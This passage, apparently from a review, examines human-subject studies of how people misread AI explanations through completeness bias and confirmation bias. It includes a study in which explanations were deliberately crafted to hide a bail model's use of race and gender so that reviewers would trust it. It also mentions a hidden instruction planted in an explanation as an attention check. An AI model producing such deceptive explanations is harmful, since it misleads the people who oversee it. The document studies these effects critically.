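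One interpretation is that readers who don't notice they are filling a gap have no reason to hesitate. Another is that people choose "cannot infer" because they are unsure, so low confidence leads them to the right answer. But Xuan and colleagues found that the least confident quarter of participants chose "cannot infer" 1.95 times on average, hardly more than the average of 1.875 for all participants. This only compares people with each other, though, and a generally confident person could still choose "cannot infer" for the one answer they doubted. On either interpretation, asking readers how sure they are would be a poor way to find those who have misread a feature importance chart.

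Participants also rated whether each explanation was "sufficiently detailed" on a seven-point scale. Model architecture is the only one of the four formats that contains the whole model, yet people rated it about 0.4 points lower than feature importance and about 0.6 points lower than the decision surface. They presumably couldn't use the detail, since they also rated model architecture by far the hardest to understand. Counterfactuals got the lowest rating for detail, and people also noticed the most gaps in them. With only four formats this could be a coincidence, but readers might plausibly be more cautious with an explanation that seems thin.

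### Whether clearer explanations mislead more

Xuan and colleagues' data only partly support their conclusion that comprehension is a "double-edged sword". They drew this conclusion because the explanations people understood best were also the ones people misread most.

In the regression, only counterfactuals scored significantly differently from model architecture on questions about what the explanation left out. Feature importance and decision surfaces scored slightly lower than architecture, but those differences could be due to chance. If clarity misled people, architecture should have scored much higher than both, because it was the hardest format to understand. There is firmer evidence that people over-interpreted counterfactuals less than the other three formats.

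The best evidence for the claim comes from comparing counterfactuals with decision surfaces. Participants judged essentially the same statement about both, that glucose and BMI were the most influential factors, and neither explanation gave enough information to judge it. People understood the decision surface much better (85% against 53%) and over-interpreted it more. About 24% recognised that the information was missing, compared with 39% for the counterfactual. However, one explanation is a coloured map and the other is a single sentence, so the result may be due to differences other than clarity.

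The claim also doesn't hold for individual readers. How well people understood what the explanations conveyed was unrelated to how well they recognised what was missing. A designer therefore can't assume that a reader who passes a comprehension test will know what the explanation leaves out. But there is no sign that understanding an explanation makes a person more likely to misread it.

Education was the only personal characteristic examined that reliably predicted noticing gaps, and each further level of education was associated with only 0.17 more correct answers out of four. A technical background helped people understand what the explanations conveyed but had no clear effect on recognising what the explanations left out. Only seven of the 200 people reported at least moderate knowledge of machine learning algorithms, so the study provides little evidence about experts.

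The scores for model architecture also depend on a debatable marking decision. One of its unanswerable statements was that blood pressure had the most impact on a particular person's prediction. Many participants seem to have agreed with statements like this because the factor was at the top of the tree. The researchers marked agreement as wrong because importance in a decision tree depends on a separate statistical criterion, not on position. However, a reader with the whole tree can try different values by hand and form a reasonable view of which factor matters most for that person, so some of the "wrong" answers may reflect a different idea of importance.

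### How readers fill the gaps

Xuan and colleagues' interviews for *Explanation Navigator*, in which one participant read a ranking of inputs into ICE curves, suggest how these mistakes happen. People were generally right when the explanation contained the answer, but when it did not, they often answered by inventing an assumption about how the explanation worked.

These readers wanted a particular piece of information and constructed it from what was on the screen, rather than simply overlooking a gap. That makes the error harder for them to notice, because they did some reasoning and reached an answer.

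The study supports the earlier results, but it comes from largely the same group, so it is not an independent replication. The researchers also ran an online study with 316 people to test a remedy, but it did not repeat the original comparison of four formats.

### Feeling of understanding before and after a test

The experiments above test particular conclusions. Chromik and colleagues instead measured how well people thought they understood a model as a whole, before and after testing that understanding. They adapted the method that Rozenblit and Keil had used to study how well people think they understand objects such as zips and toilets.

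The model was a random forest, which combined the votes of 100 decision trees to predict the risk that a borrower would default. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, with each cell shaded red or blue according to how much that input had raised or lowered the predicted risk. The shading came from SHAP values, so each row was a local explanation, and participants had to work out how the model behaved overall. They could load other requests and enter made-up ones to see what the model would predict.

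Forty people did the study on a video call with a moderator, and 107 did it online alone. After exploring the table, they wrote down how they thought the model worked, predicted its output in eight tests and saw their results. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at each stage. The online group also gave a rating at the start, when they had seen the model's predictions without explanations.

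| Stage | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing their own account | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting the model's output | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

By the end, 63% of the moderated participants and 72% of the online participants rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations. They had some reason to, since the moderated group got an average of 2.85 of the eight tests right and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing.

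Chromik and colleagues conclude that the explanations gave people an illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion seems real, but the explanations can't have caused all of it. The researchers had told participants that a rating of 4 meant understanding the relative importance of the inputs, and the online group already averaged 4.33 before seeing any explanation. Their ratings rose by only 0.42 points after they saw the explanations, and some of that rise may have come from spending more time with the model. The study can't separate the two effects because it had no group that spent the same time on predictions without explanations and then took the same test.

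The large drop at the end is also ambiguous. Anyone who learns they scored three out of eight will probably rate their own understanding lower, whatever they thought the explanation covered. The drop after writing is better evidence, because nobody had yet told the participants they were wrong. It was significant in the moderated group but not in the online group, where people spent less time writing.

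Six of the moderated participants thought aloud, and their comments connect the general feeling to completeness bias. All six realised that the inputs interacted, but they often over- or underestimated how much. To remember what they had seen, some made up short rules from a few inputs, such as "self-employed people in rural areas are high risk", and missed that another input, such as gender, also mattered. Such a rule can feel like understanding the model because it fits the rows the person remembers.

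### Reading a statement about the model as a fact about the world

An explanation can also lead readers to conclusions about the world outside the model. Suppose an employee reads in a counterfactual explanation that a salary model would have predicted higher pay for him if he had owned an office plant. This might be true of the model, since well-paid people may have nicer offices, but it gives him no good reason to buy a plant.

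Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether people make this mistake by asking participants to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. A control group heard nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI system had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000, and a third group also received a counterfactual for each of nine factors. Some of the factors plausibly raise pay, such as a master's degree. Others are irrelevant, such as a plant, or more likely to result from high pay, such as renting a penthouse.

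For each factor, participants rated from 0 to 100 whether they expected people with that factor to earn more, and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it to raise his salary. Someone who understands that penthouses are a sign of wealth rather than a cause of it should give a high rating to the expectation and a low one to the recommendation.

In the first experiment, with 93 people, those who saw counterfactuals rated the recommendations higher than the other two groups did. The effect was small, accounting for about 3% of the variation, and did not show up for factors such as the degree, which people already recommended strongly.

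The group that saw counterfactuals and the group that saw only the prediction did not differ significantly in how strongly they expected plant owners to earn more. The counterfactuals should have raised that expectation if people had treated them as evidence that plants go with high salaries, and so as some evidence of a cause. A small update on those grounds might have been reasonable. The second experiment, with 271 people, repeated both results. Apparently the "if Tom had" wording made people think of the factors as things to act on without making them seem more predictive.

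In that experiment, Tešić and Hahn also gave half of the participants a warning. They told those in this half who saw counterfactuals that AI systems learn correlations, that a factor correlated with higher salary need not cause it, and that the explanations also described these correlations. With the warning, these participants' recommendations fell to about the level of people who saw the prediction but no counterfactuals.

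This is encouraging, but the warning was prominent. Participants read it on a separate page and saw a reminder before answering questions about the factors, and the whole study took less than nine minutes. People may pay less attention to a similar note at the bottom of a bank's letter. The researchers also made up the AI system and its factors, so the experiment can't show how often real counterfactuals lead people to make this kind of mistake.

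### Concluding that a model ignores what an explanation omits

The most consequential form of completeness bias may be assuming that a model doesn't use any input its explanation omits. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) showed how someone could exploit this assumption to get people to trust a discriminatory model.

Lakkaraju and Bastani recruited 47 law students and asked them which facts about a defendant a model should and should not use to predict whether the person would flee or reoffend if released on bail. The students objected most to race and gender. They most wanted the model to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the facts the students most wanted.

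An explanation can predict such a model's outputs accurately without mentioning race, because other facts can stand in for it. The paper proves this with a simple case in which two inputs always have the same value and the model checks whether the forbidden one is above zero. An explanation that checks the permitted input instead will match the model's output every time, which counts as perfect fidelity. But it is a false account of what the model computed, because the model never uses the permitted input.

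The researchers produced three explanations, each a set of rules that matched the bail model's outputs in 97% to 99% of cases. They showed 41 of the students either one of these explanations or the actual model, which was also a readable set of rules, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Share who would deploy the model |
|---|---|
| The actual model | 9.1% |
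| Explanation with race, gender and the wanted facts | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 70% |
| Explanation with the wanted facts but not race or gender | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, so 9.1% is a single student. The paper's headline claim that a misleading explanation made people 9.8 times more likely to trust the model is therefore much too precise. But the gap between explanations that included race and gender and those that didn't is too large to dismiss, and the students' written reasons were also mostly about whether race and gender appeared.

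The students were only partly at fault, because the explanation was supposed to describe the model, it matched nearly all the model's outputs, and someone had designed it to deceive them. Unlike Xuan and colleagues' participants, who went beyond true explanations, these students trusted one that was false in the respect they cared about. Still, they inferred that the model didn't use an input because the rules didn't include it, and high fidelity can't support that inference.

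Confirmation bias may also have played a part, as Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest, because they built the explanations from the students' own views about what a fair model should use. The cleanest test would be the difference between 70% and 88%, where the only planned change was adding the facts the students wanted. In groups this small, that is a difference of one or two people.

All the students had read that the explanations were correlational and not causal, but this evidently didn't protect them. Tešić and Hahn's warning, also about correlation and causation, did work, probably because it described the mistake their participants were about to make. The law students needed a different warning, that the model might use race even though the explanation did not mention it. In a small follow-up, six other students could explore the model through several explanations, including ones that showed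 how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six students trusted the model.

### Laypeople with little at stake

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public or students, and misreading an explanation had no consequences for them. Xuan and colleagues paid everyone £2.75 for completing about 13 minutes of questions. The law students were the closest to professionals, and 16 of the 47 claimed in-depth knowledge of bail decisions, but their answers did not affect any defendant. A loan applicant reading about her own refusal might be more careful, or more eager to find a simple reason.

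In Chromik and colleagues' study, extra care seemed to improve people's predictions only slightly. People with a moderator spent an average of 9.8 minutes exploring the explanations, compared with 3.8 minutes for people online. Their predictions were closer to the model's by only about a fifth of a question, and they still got fewer than three of the eight tests right. The researchers recruited the groups in different ways, so time may not be the only reason for the difference.

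The experiments also record only what people say they believe or would do. Someone who wrongly believes that glucose and BMI mattered most to a prediction may never act on that belief, and a reader who recommends an office plant in a survey may not buy one. Lakkaraju and Bastani asked students to decide whether to deploy a model, but the students made that decision from a single explanation, without a record of how the model had performed or a colleague to question it.

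## Experiments on readers who already hold a view

An experiment on confirmation bias has to record people's beliefs before showing them an explanation. It then has to vary independently whether the explanation agrees with those beliefs and whether the AI's prediction is right.

Suppose a loan officer says that missed payments are the best sign that a borrower will default. She then sees four kinds of case and decides each time whether to accept the AI's prediction. The table shows how three readers would behave in her place.

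| Reader | Explanation agrees, AI right | Explanation agrees, AI wrong | Explanation disagrees, AI right | Explanation disagrees, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts whatever the AI predicts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Can tell good predictions from bad | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Has confirmation bias | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |

An experimenter who used only correct predictions couldn't tell the first two readers apart. One who never asked what readers already believed would see the biased reader accept half of the correct predictions and half of the incorrect ones, and might conclude that she was guessing. The experiment also needs a group that sees predictions without explanations, because people may be reacting to the prediction alone.

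It matters whether the explanation agrees with the officer's answer or with her beliefs about the inputs. In a yes-or-no task, if she and the AI give different answers, one of them must be right, so she had already got right every case where the AI wrongly contradicts her. Using her beliefs about inputs avoids this problem, because a chart can have missed payments at the top whether the prediction is right or wrong.

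Even the pattern in the bottom row, like the engineer's distrust of a chart that contradicted her, can be reasonable when people don't know how reliable the explanations are. None of the experiments below meets the whole standard, but several meet parts of it.

### An investment game with unfamiliar inputs

Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, ran two experiments on how explanations change people's beliefs about inputs. In the first, 607 laypeople played an investment game for real money. The investor started with 10 units and saw ten facts about a borrower, such as how patient, agreeable or competitive the person was. She could keep the units or invest them, ending up with 20 if the borrower repaid and nothing if not. The borrowers were real people who had decided in an earlier study whether they would repay.

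Participants made decisions about ten borrowers alone, then made twenty more decisions with an AI's prediction of whether each borrower would repay. Finally, they decided about the first ten borrowers again without the AI, and nobody told them that these were the same people. According to Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz's *Supplementary material*, 306 participants saw only the predictions. The other 301 also saw LIME explanations, with a green bar for each trait that counted towards repayment and a red bar for each that counted against it. Longer bars meant stronger effects, and there were no numbers.

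The researchers inferred participants' views of each trait from how strongly it affected who got an investment, rather than asking them directly. At the start, agreeableness affected participants' choices most, but the bars showed that it had little effect on the AI's predictions. Those depended most on competitiveness, which lowered predicted repayment, and patience, which raised it. Participants were already more likely to invest in patient people and less likely to invest in competitive ones.

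| Trait | Effect shown by the bars | Change in weight while bars were visible | Change after the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | Strong, against repayment | +240% | +149% |
| Patience | Strong, for repayment | +95% | +59% |
| Agreeableness | Almost none | −45% | No significant change |

These changes are the effect of adding explanations to the predictions. Predictions alone had no significant lasting effect on how people weighed the traits.

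Bauer and colleagues attribute the pattern in the last column to confirmation bias, because the lasting changes were all in the direction people already favoured. Reasonable distrust of the bars doesn't explain this well. People relied on agreeableness less while its bar was visible, which they had no reason to do unless they believed the bar. If they did believe it, they had no reason to return to their old habit afterwards.

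A better rival explanation is that people may remember a long red bar better than a missing one, much as they neglect absent causes in other tasks. The traits that confirmed people's views had long bars, and the trait that contradicted them had almost no bar. To separate this memory effect from confirmation bias, the experiment would have needed a long bar pointing the opposite way from what participants expected.

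Explanations also made people worse at the game. With the AI's help, people who saw explanations made the more profitable choice 57.5% of the time, compared with 63.1% for people who saw only predictions. The gap was about as large once the AI was removed (56.5% against 62.7%).

Much of the harm came from decisions about the most competitive borrowers. When the AI predicted that one of them would repay, people who saw explanations refused to invest 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for those who didn't. Both groups guessed, roughly correctly, that the AI was right about 71% of the time, so the people who saw explanations weren't more sceptical of it in general.

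Participants may have counted competitiveness twice. The AI had already factored it in and still predicted that the borrower would repay, so a participant who saw the red bar and marked the borrower down was applying the same penalty again. Participants' existing suspicion of competitive people probably made it easier to misread how the bars relate to the prediction. That suspicion had little basis in the researchers' data, where 77.4% of the most competitive borrowers repaid, compared with 79.8% of the others.

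### Property professionals with recorded beliefs

In the second experiment, Bauer and colleagues measured beliefs directly. They recruited 153 property professionals, averaging 13.8 years in the industry, to estimate asking prices per square metre for flats in Frankfurt and Cologne. The flats differed only in their city, whether they had a balcony, and whether their district had a low, average or high share of Green party voters.

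For each of four flats, the professionals set a slider for each characteristic to show how much it added to or took off the price, from −€2,500 to +€2,500. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Next they priced eight other flats, either with no help, with an AI's predicted price, or with the predicted price and a SHAP value in euros for each characteristic. Then they set the sliders for the first four flats again.

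People who had seen explanations moved their sliders by an average of €299, compared with €165 for those who had seen only predictions and €166 for those who had no help. So people learned about the inputs from the explanations but apparently not from the predictions alone.

Bauer and colleagues counted an explanation as confirming a belief if both had the same sign, for example if the professional believed that a balcony raises the price and the SHAP value for the balcony was positive. Explanations confirmed beliefs in 49.6% of cases. They then estimated how closely people's final beliefs followed the SHAP values, controlling for their initial beliefs. The table shows how many cents a final belief rose for each extra euro in the SHAP value.

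| Beliefs | Explanation contradicted the belief | Explanation confirmed the belief |
|---|---|---|
| All | 30 cents | 47 cents |
| Held with low confidence | 34 cents | 45 cents |
| Held with high confidence | 15 cents | 45 cents |

Overall, explanations had about 1.5 times as much influence when they confirmed a belief as when they contradicted it. For confident beliefs, they had three times as much, while for unconfident ones the difference was not statistically significant. Confident people followed confirming explanations no more closely than unconfident people did, but they were influenced much less by explanations that contradicted them.

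The researchers argue that someone following Bayes' rule would give both kinds of explanation the same weight, but this is true only if she knows how reliable the explanations are. The engineer in the earlier example lost trust in the tool because she was 90% sure of a belief that its chart contradicted. If she had been only 50% sure, her trust would have stayed the same whatever the chart showed, because neither result would have given her reason for suspicion. A rational reader would therefore also resist contradiction mainly when she was confident, which is the pattern in the table.

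It is also unclear whether confidence in a belief increased the extra influence of confirming explanations. That extra influence was 30 cents for confident beliefs and 11 cents for the others. The difference is only about 1.6 times its standard error if the two sets of beliefs are treated as independent, which is below the usual threshold for significance.

All the professionals saw explanations from the same AI, so whether an explanation agreed with someone depended on what that person already thought. The analysis compares beliefs held by the same person, which rules out the explanation that some people were more stubborn than others. But a person may still be easier to persuade about some characteristics than others, for example if they have firm evidence about balconies and only a hunch about Green voters.

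The experiment also didn't vary whether the AI was right, so it can't show whether resisting contradiction made people's beliefs less accurate. It is still good evidence that professionals learn more from explanations that match their existing views.

### Carrying a pattern to another city

As a last task, each professional priced one flat in Chemnitz, a mid-sized city in eastern Germany, without any help. The AI's training data did not include Chemnitz, and the researchers' own analysis found that different factors drive prices there. The professionals' average estimates per square metre were:

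| Earlier help | Few Green voters | Many Green voters |
|---|---|---|
| None | €4,752 | €5,231 |
| Predictions | €5,141 | €4,600 |
| Predictions and explanations | €3,140 | €6,092 |

In the explanations for Frankfurt and Cologne, a low share of Green voters lowered the price by about €613 and a high share raised it by about €652, a difference of €1,265. Professionals who had seen these explanations priced the Chemnitz flats as if the difference were €2,952. Most of the effect came from the people whose beliefs about Green voters had changed most.

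A belief about one market can be a reasonable starting point for another when you know little else, but these professionals probably knew that Chemnitz was different. They also applied more than twice the difference they had seen. They mistook a pattern in an AI's prices for two cities for a fact about housing in general. Recommending an office plant because a counterfactual mentioned one is the same kind of mistake, which doesn't require confirmation bias.

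Each professional priced only one Chemnitz flat, so the averages come from small groups. The result for many Green voters was significant only at the 10% level, and the three groups' estimates didn't differ significantly in accuracy.

### Accepting predictions without a prior view

Some experiments report confirmation bias without having given people a view to confirm. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) showed people a photo of a bird with an explanation of an AI's prediction and asked how confident they were that the prediction was right. They tested four explanation methods with 50 people each. Two produced heatmaps of the photo, and the other two matched parts of it to patches from photos in the AI's training data.

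Participants judged 66% to 76% of the correct predictions and 54% to 67% of the wrong ones to be correct, depending on the method. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias. But they had hidden the species names and chosen birds that non-experts would struggle to identify, so that participants couldn't use prior knowledge. Someone who can't identify the bird and doesn't know what the AI called it has no existing view for the explanation to confirm.

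At most, participants believed that AI systems are usually right, and acting on that belief means accepting the AI. It is also unclear whether the explanations made them more accepting, because there was no group without explanations. With the names hidden, such a group would have had nothing to judge. Someone who assumed that the AI was right two-thirds of the time and learned little from the heatmaps could reasonably have given similar answers.

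The experiment is more informative about whether explanations help people catch errors. In another task, participants saw explanations for four possible species and had to choose the correct species. With one type of heatmap, they succeeded 71% of the time when the AI's prediction was correct, but only 26% of the time when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

A side result from Kim and colleagues comes closer to confirmation bias. They repeated the choice task with photos of everyday objects and told some participants what was in the photo, which slightly reduced their accuracy. The researchers suggest that these participants may have favoured heatmaps that fitted the object neatly, even though a neat fit was a poor guide to which prediction was correct. There are other possible explanations for the difference.

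### How prior beliefs distort comparisons of methods

Readers' beliefs can mislead researchers even when the readers behave sensibly. Psychologists call it "belief bias" when people judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows. For example, people often reject the valid argument that if birds are animals and animals can't fly, then birds can't fly. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) looks for a similar problem in tests of explanation methods.

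A common way to test an explanation is to ask people to predict what the model will output. González and colleagues did this with models that answer a question by picking out words from a passage. They compared two methods, gradients and integrated gradients, for highlighting the words that mattered to the model, and also tested no highlighting. After each prediction, participants saw the model's actual answer.

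One model was good at the task and got about 75% of the questions right. The researchers trained the other to follow an odd rule: take the last word of the question and pick the first place it appears in the passage. If the question was "Who designed the bridge?", it would answer "bridge". The table shows how often people correctly predicted each model's answer, leaving out the first 15 questions as practice.

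| Model | No highlighting | Integrated gradients | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good model | 45% | 84% | 79% |
| Model with the odd rule | 16% | 58% | 69% |

With the odd model, where knowing the right answer helped little, gradients did better than integrated gradients by 11 points, a significant difference. A researcher who tested only the good model would probably choose integrated gradients.

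The ranking changed again in a second experiment, where people looked at highlights from two models and chose the one they expected to perform better. When one model was good and the other followed the odd rule, people chose correctly 95% of the time with integrated gradients and 89% with gradients, but the difference was not significant. When the worse model was mediocre instead, they chose correctly 85% of the time with gradients but only 52% with integrated gradients. About half of the comments on integrated gradients in this comparison complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant.

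Expecting a good model to give the right answer is a sound strategy, so none of this shows that readers were irrational. Even the people without highlighting, who kept giving the true answer for the odd model about half the time, may have had nothing better to try if they hadn't spotted the rule. The bias is in the researcher's conclusion, when readers' own knowledge makes an explanation look more useful than it is.

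However, the experiment doesn't fully isolate prior belief. The odd model's rule was simpler than the good model's as well as further from what people expected, and gradients may just be better at revealing a rule that depends on a single word. The practical point still holds, because the method that worked better on one model worked worse on another.

### Judging a saliency map by one's own highlights

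In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) describe a form of the bias that concerns the explanation itself, which they call explanation confirmation bias. Readers may think well of a saliency map if it highlights the words they think it should. The researchers noticed this bias in themselves while preparing their experiment. They rated a map highly if it picked out the words they would have chosen, and felt frustrated if it didn't.

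The 136 participants judged whether an AI had answered questions about short texts correctly. Each saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and the type of explanation varied between groups. Some saw saliency maps made from a language model with integrated gradients or a related method. Others saw words that people in an earlier part of the study had highlighted to justify their own answers, although the researchers told everyone that the explanations came from an AI. Other groups saw no explanations.

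Participants thought the human highlights were higher quality than the integrated-gradients maps, but only when the answer was correct. Pafla and colleagues take this as a sign that people shared an idea of which words should be highlighted and rated maps lower when they didn't match it.

Participants were never asked which words they expected, so the evidence is indirect. Human highlights may have got better ratings because they were more useful. People who saw them rated them as more helpful and took less time than people who saw integrated gradients. Maps that highlighted only the AI's answer in the text did about as well as the human highlights on both measures.

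Comparing a map with the words you would have chosen is a fair way to check an answer, because a map that points to the sentence you would have cited gives you some reason to think the answer is right, but it is a bad way to check whether the map is faithful, because the model may have used quite different words from the ones a person would use. The researchers were assessing the maps as explanations of a model, so their own reaction is the clearer example of bias, even if it is only an anecdote.

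The ratings also poorly predicted how well people did. Participants correctly judged 95% of the right answers but only 52% of the wrong ones. Those with integrated gradients, the least popular maps, judged 81% of all answers correctly, compared with 72% for those with human highlights and 79% for those who saw the same questions without explanations, though these differences were not significant.

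### Reading less when the AI agrees

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) gave participants data about 15 university students and recorded their predictions of whether each would graduate or drop out. Participants then saw the AI's suggestion and gave a final answer. Some got no explanation, while others saw the important facts highlighted in the data table, drawn as a bar chart or described in text. The analysis covers 283 people. The AI was right about 73% of the time.

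The researchers had planned to study trust but changed direction after discovering how little attention people paid to the explanations. In one task, the explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong option, and 87% of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check didn't follow it. In 45% of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation.

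The 87% probably overstates how often people ignore explanations. The hidden instruction was in the easiest task, and the AI agreed with every participant's first answer, so participants had little reason to read the explanation. They still seem to have taken the study seriously, since their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's suggestions.

People took only 54% as long to give their final answer when the AI agreed with their first one as when it disagreed. This resembles the asymmetry that Ditto and Lopez found with medical tests, where people were quicker to accept good news. But it needn't be a bias, because there is less to gain from checking an answer that is more likely to be right. If a person is right 65.5% of the time, the AI is right 73% of the time and their errors are independent, then an answer they share is right about 84% of the time. The time saving was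 also similar for people who had no explanation to read, so it is better evidence of how people respond to agreement than of how they read explanations.

Mistakes that a person and the AI share go almost entirely uncorrected. The explanation may be the only warning of such a mistake, but people are least likely to read it closely when the AI agrees with them. After the AI agreed with them, participants changed their answer in only 0.68% of cases.

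When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 43% of the time. They switched in 48% of the cases where the AI was right and 34% of the cases where it was wrong. These rates imply that the AI was right in about 64% of the disagreements, so participants would have been right that often if they had always switched. They were actually right in about 55%.

So participants would have done better to give up their own answers more often. Keeping them wasn't necessarily irrational, because nobody told participants after each case who had been right, and they had little way of knowing that the AI was more accurate. People who had spent longer on their first answer were less likely to give it up. They may have become attached to it, as the researchers suggest, or had better reasons for it.

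Explanations could overcome this resistance. Compared with no explanation, the odds of switching were about five times as high with a bar chart and six and a half times as high with text, although both estimates are very uncertain. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read text explanations switched in 77% of disagreements when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong, so they gave up correct answers almost as readily as incorrect ones. Overreliance was a bigger problem for these readers than confirmation bias, which would have led them to keep their own answers.

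### Choosing whether to see an explanation

In all these experiments, the researchers chose what people would see, but confirmation bias can also affect what people look for. In Chan's loan-officer experiment, released through the US National Bureau of Economic Research, people sought out an AI's predictions but avoided its explanations.

Avoiding explanations would count as biased search if people did it more when they expected to dislike the reasons. A loan officer, for instance, might prefer not to learn that a prediction she wants to follow depends on the applicant's race. Avoiding explanations in general is not confirmation bias, because a reader who wanted support for her view would ask for the explanations she expected to agree with. Someone who plans to follow the prediction whatever the reasons has nothing to gain from reading them, and would avoid them without any bias.

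A better test of biased search would let people choose which information to see. Bauer and colleagues did something similar in their investment game. Before and after the rounds with the AI, participants chose three of the ten traits to see for one more borrower, with money at stake. The researchers used these choices only to check their other results, but the method would suit a study of search. In such a study, a biased participant would keep choosing to see agreeableness after twenty rounds of bars showing that it hardly mattered.

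## Professionals and researchers reading explanations in their own work

Experts might misread explanations less than laypeople, because they know the subject and have more at stake. The property professionals in Bauer and colleagues' experiment still learned more from explanations that matched their existing beliefs, but they were pricing flats for a study. The experiments and cases below are closer to people's ordinary work.

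### Employment counsellors and a risk rating

Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, ran a field experiment in a European country's public employment agency. When someone registers as unemployed, a counsellor rates the risk that the person will stay out of work for a year or more as low, medium or high. From October 2019 to June 2020, counsellors at six job centres saw an algorithm's rating, kept it or replaced it, and rated their confidence in the final rating from 1 to 5. At three of these centres, chosen at random, they also saw a SHAP explanation.

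The algorithm used 95 inputs, but the explanation listed only six. For a high rating, it listed the six that had raised the risk most, so the counsellor saw nothing in the person's favour. For a low rating, it listed only inputs that had lowered the risk, and for a medium rating, it listed three of each. This display seems likely to encourage completeness bias, but the researchers didn't ask counsellors what they thought the explanation left out.

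The researchers wanted to know whether counsellors became more confident when an explanation matched their own ideas about unemployment. They inferred those ideas from the final ratings, using a statistical model to find the seven inputs that best predicted those ratings. These included age, past long-term unemployment and a social integration subsidy. The researchers then counted how many of the seven were among the six inputs in each explanation. The table gives counsellors' average confidence, calculated from the paper's regression coefficients.

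| What counsellors saw | None of the seven inputs in the explanation | Four or more of them |
|---|---|---|
| Rating only | 3.88 | 3.73 |
| Rating and explanation | 3.63 | 3.77 |

Wan and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, but explanations that matched hardly raised confidence. Most of the effect came from explanations with none of the usual inputs, which lowered confidence by a quarter of a point. A counsellor who sees six unfamiliar reasons for a rating may be right to trust it less, like the engineer who doubted a surprising chart. Such cases were also uncommon. Judging by the standard errors, they were only about a fifth as common as cases with at most one of the seven inputs. When the researchers used that larger group as the comparison, the overall effect fell from 0.28 points to 0.08.

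The seven inputs may not represent the counsellors' own beliefs either, because counsellors saw the algorithm's rating before giving their final one. If they usually kept the algorithm's rating, the seven inputs reflect the algorithm as much as they do the counsellors.

A second analysis avoids this problem by using the inputs associated with counsellors overruling the algorithm. When counsellors raised the risk, explanations containing at least two of these inputs increased their confidence by 0.18 points, and explanations containing none reduced it by 0.09. This looks more like confirmation bias, but the researchers counted shared inputs without checking whether each one raised or lowered the risk. Suppose a counsellor raises an applicant's rating from low to medium because she thinks people from outside the EU struggle to find work. If the explanation for the low rating included "non-EU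 citizen", the algorithm had treated it as lowering the risk. The study would count this as a match even though the explanation contradicts her reasoning.

The statistical tests also make the results look firmer than they are, because they compare individual cases although the researchers randomised whole job centres. There are only 20 ways to choose three centres out of six, so a test that reshuffled centres could not give a p-value below 5%. Wan and colleagues reply that the effect grew as the difference in overlap grew, and that differences between centres would not easily explain this pattern.

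The experiment measured confidence, not accuracy, so it can't show whether explanations made the ratings worse. The researchers worry that a counsellor with two equally high-risk clients will give scarce help to the one whose rating she feels surer about. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

### Data scientists looking for faults

Counsellors can't easily check whether an explanation is right. Data scientists have more training in how models work, and a researcher can plant faults for them to find. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues planted faults and watched 11 data scientists use either SHAP or a generalised additive model, which is simple enough to draw as one curve per input. They also surveyed another 197 data scientists. They concluded that data scientists trusted the tools too much and often misused them, and that few could accurately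 describe what the charts showed. Watching 11 people can show how someone misses a fault, but 11 is too few for a good estimate of how often data scientists do.

*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) reports interviews with ten machine-learning practitioners who used a different explanation tool. Most could answer questions with it, but they struggled with background concepts such as prior class probabilities (how common each outcome is before seeing any inputs). The paper recommends tutorials even for experienced practitioners. Technical training evidently doesn't guarantee that someone can read a particular chart, which fits Xuan and colleagues' finding that a technical background had no clear effect on noticing gaps.

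### Pathologists and estimates from an AI

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology staff, more than half with over 15 years' experience, to do the routine task of estimating the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, they estimated the same images again while seeing an AI's prediction. In each round, they had a ten-second timer for half of the images.

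The AI's display included explanations in the form of one example each of a tumour cell and a normal cell, and coloured dots that participants could turn on to mark the cells the AI had detected. Everyone who saw the prediction also had these explanations, so the experiment tests how people respond to predictions but can't isolate the effect of the explanations.

The researchers looked at cases where the first estimate, the AI's estimate and the final estimate were all wrong in the same direction. For each extra point between the first estimate and the AI's, the final estimate was about 0.61 points further from the AI's. This pattern can arise without confirmation bias. If a pathologist always moves her estimate 39% of the way towards the AI's, and she first estimates 40% while the AI estimates 60%, she ends up at 47.8%. That is 12.2 points from the AI's estimate, or 0.61 times the original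 gap.

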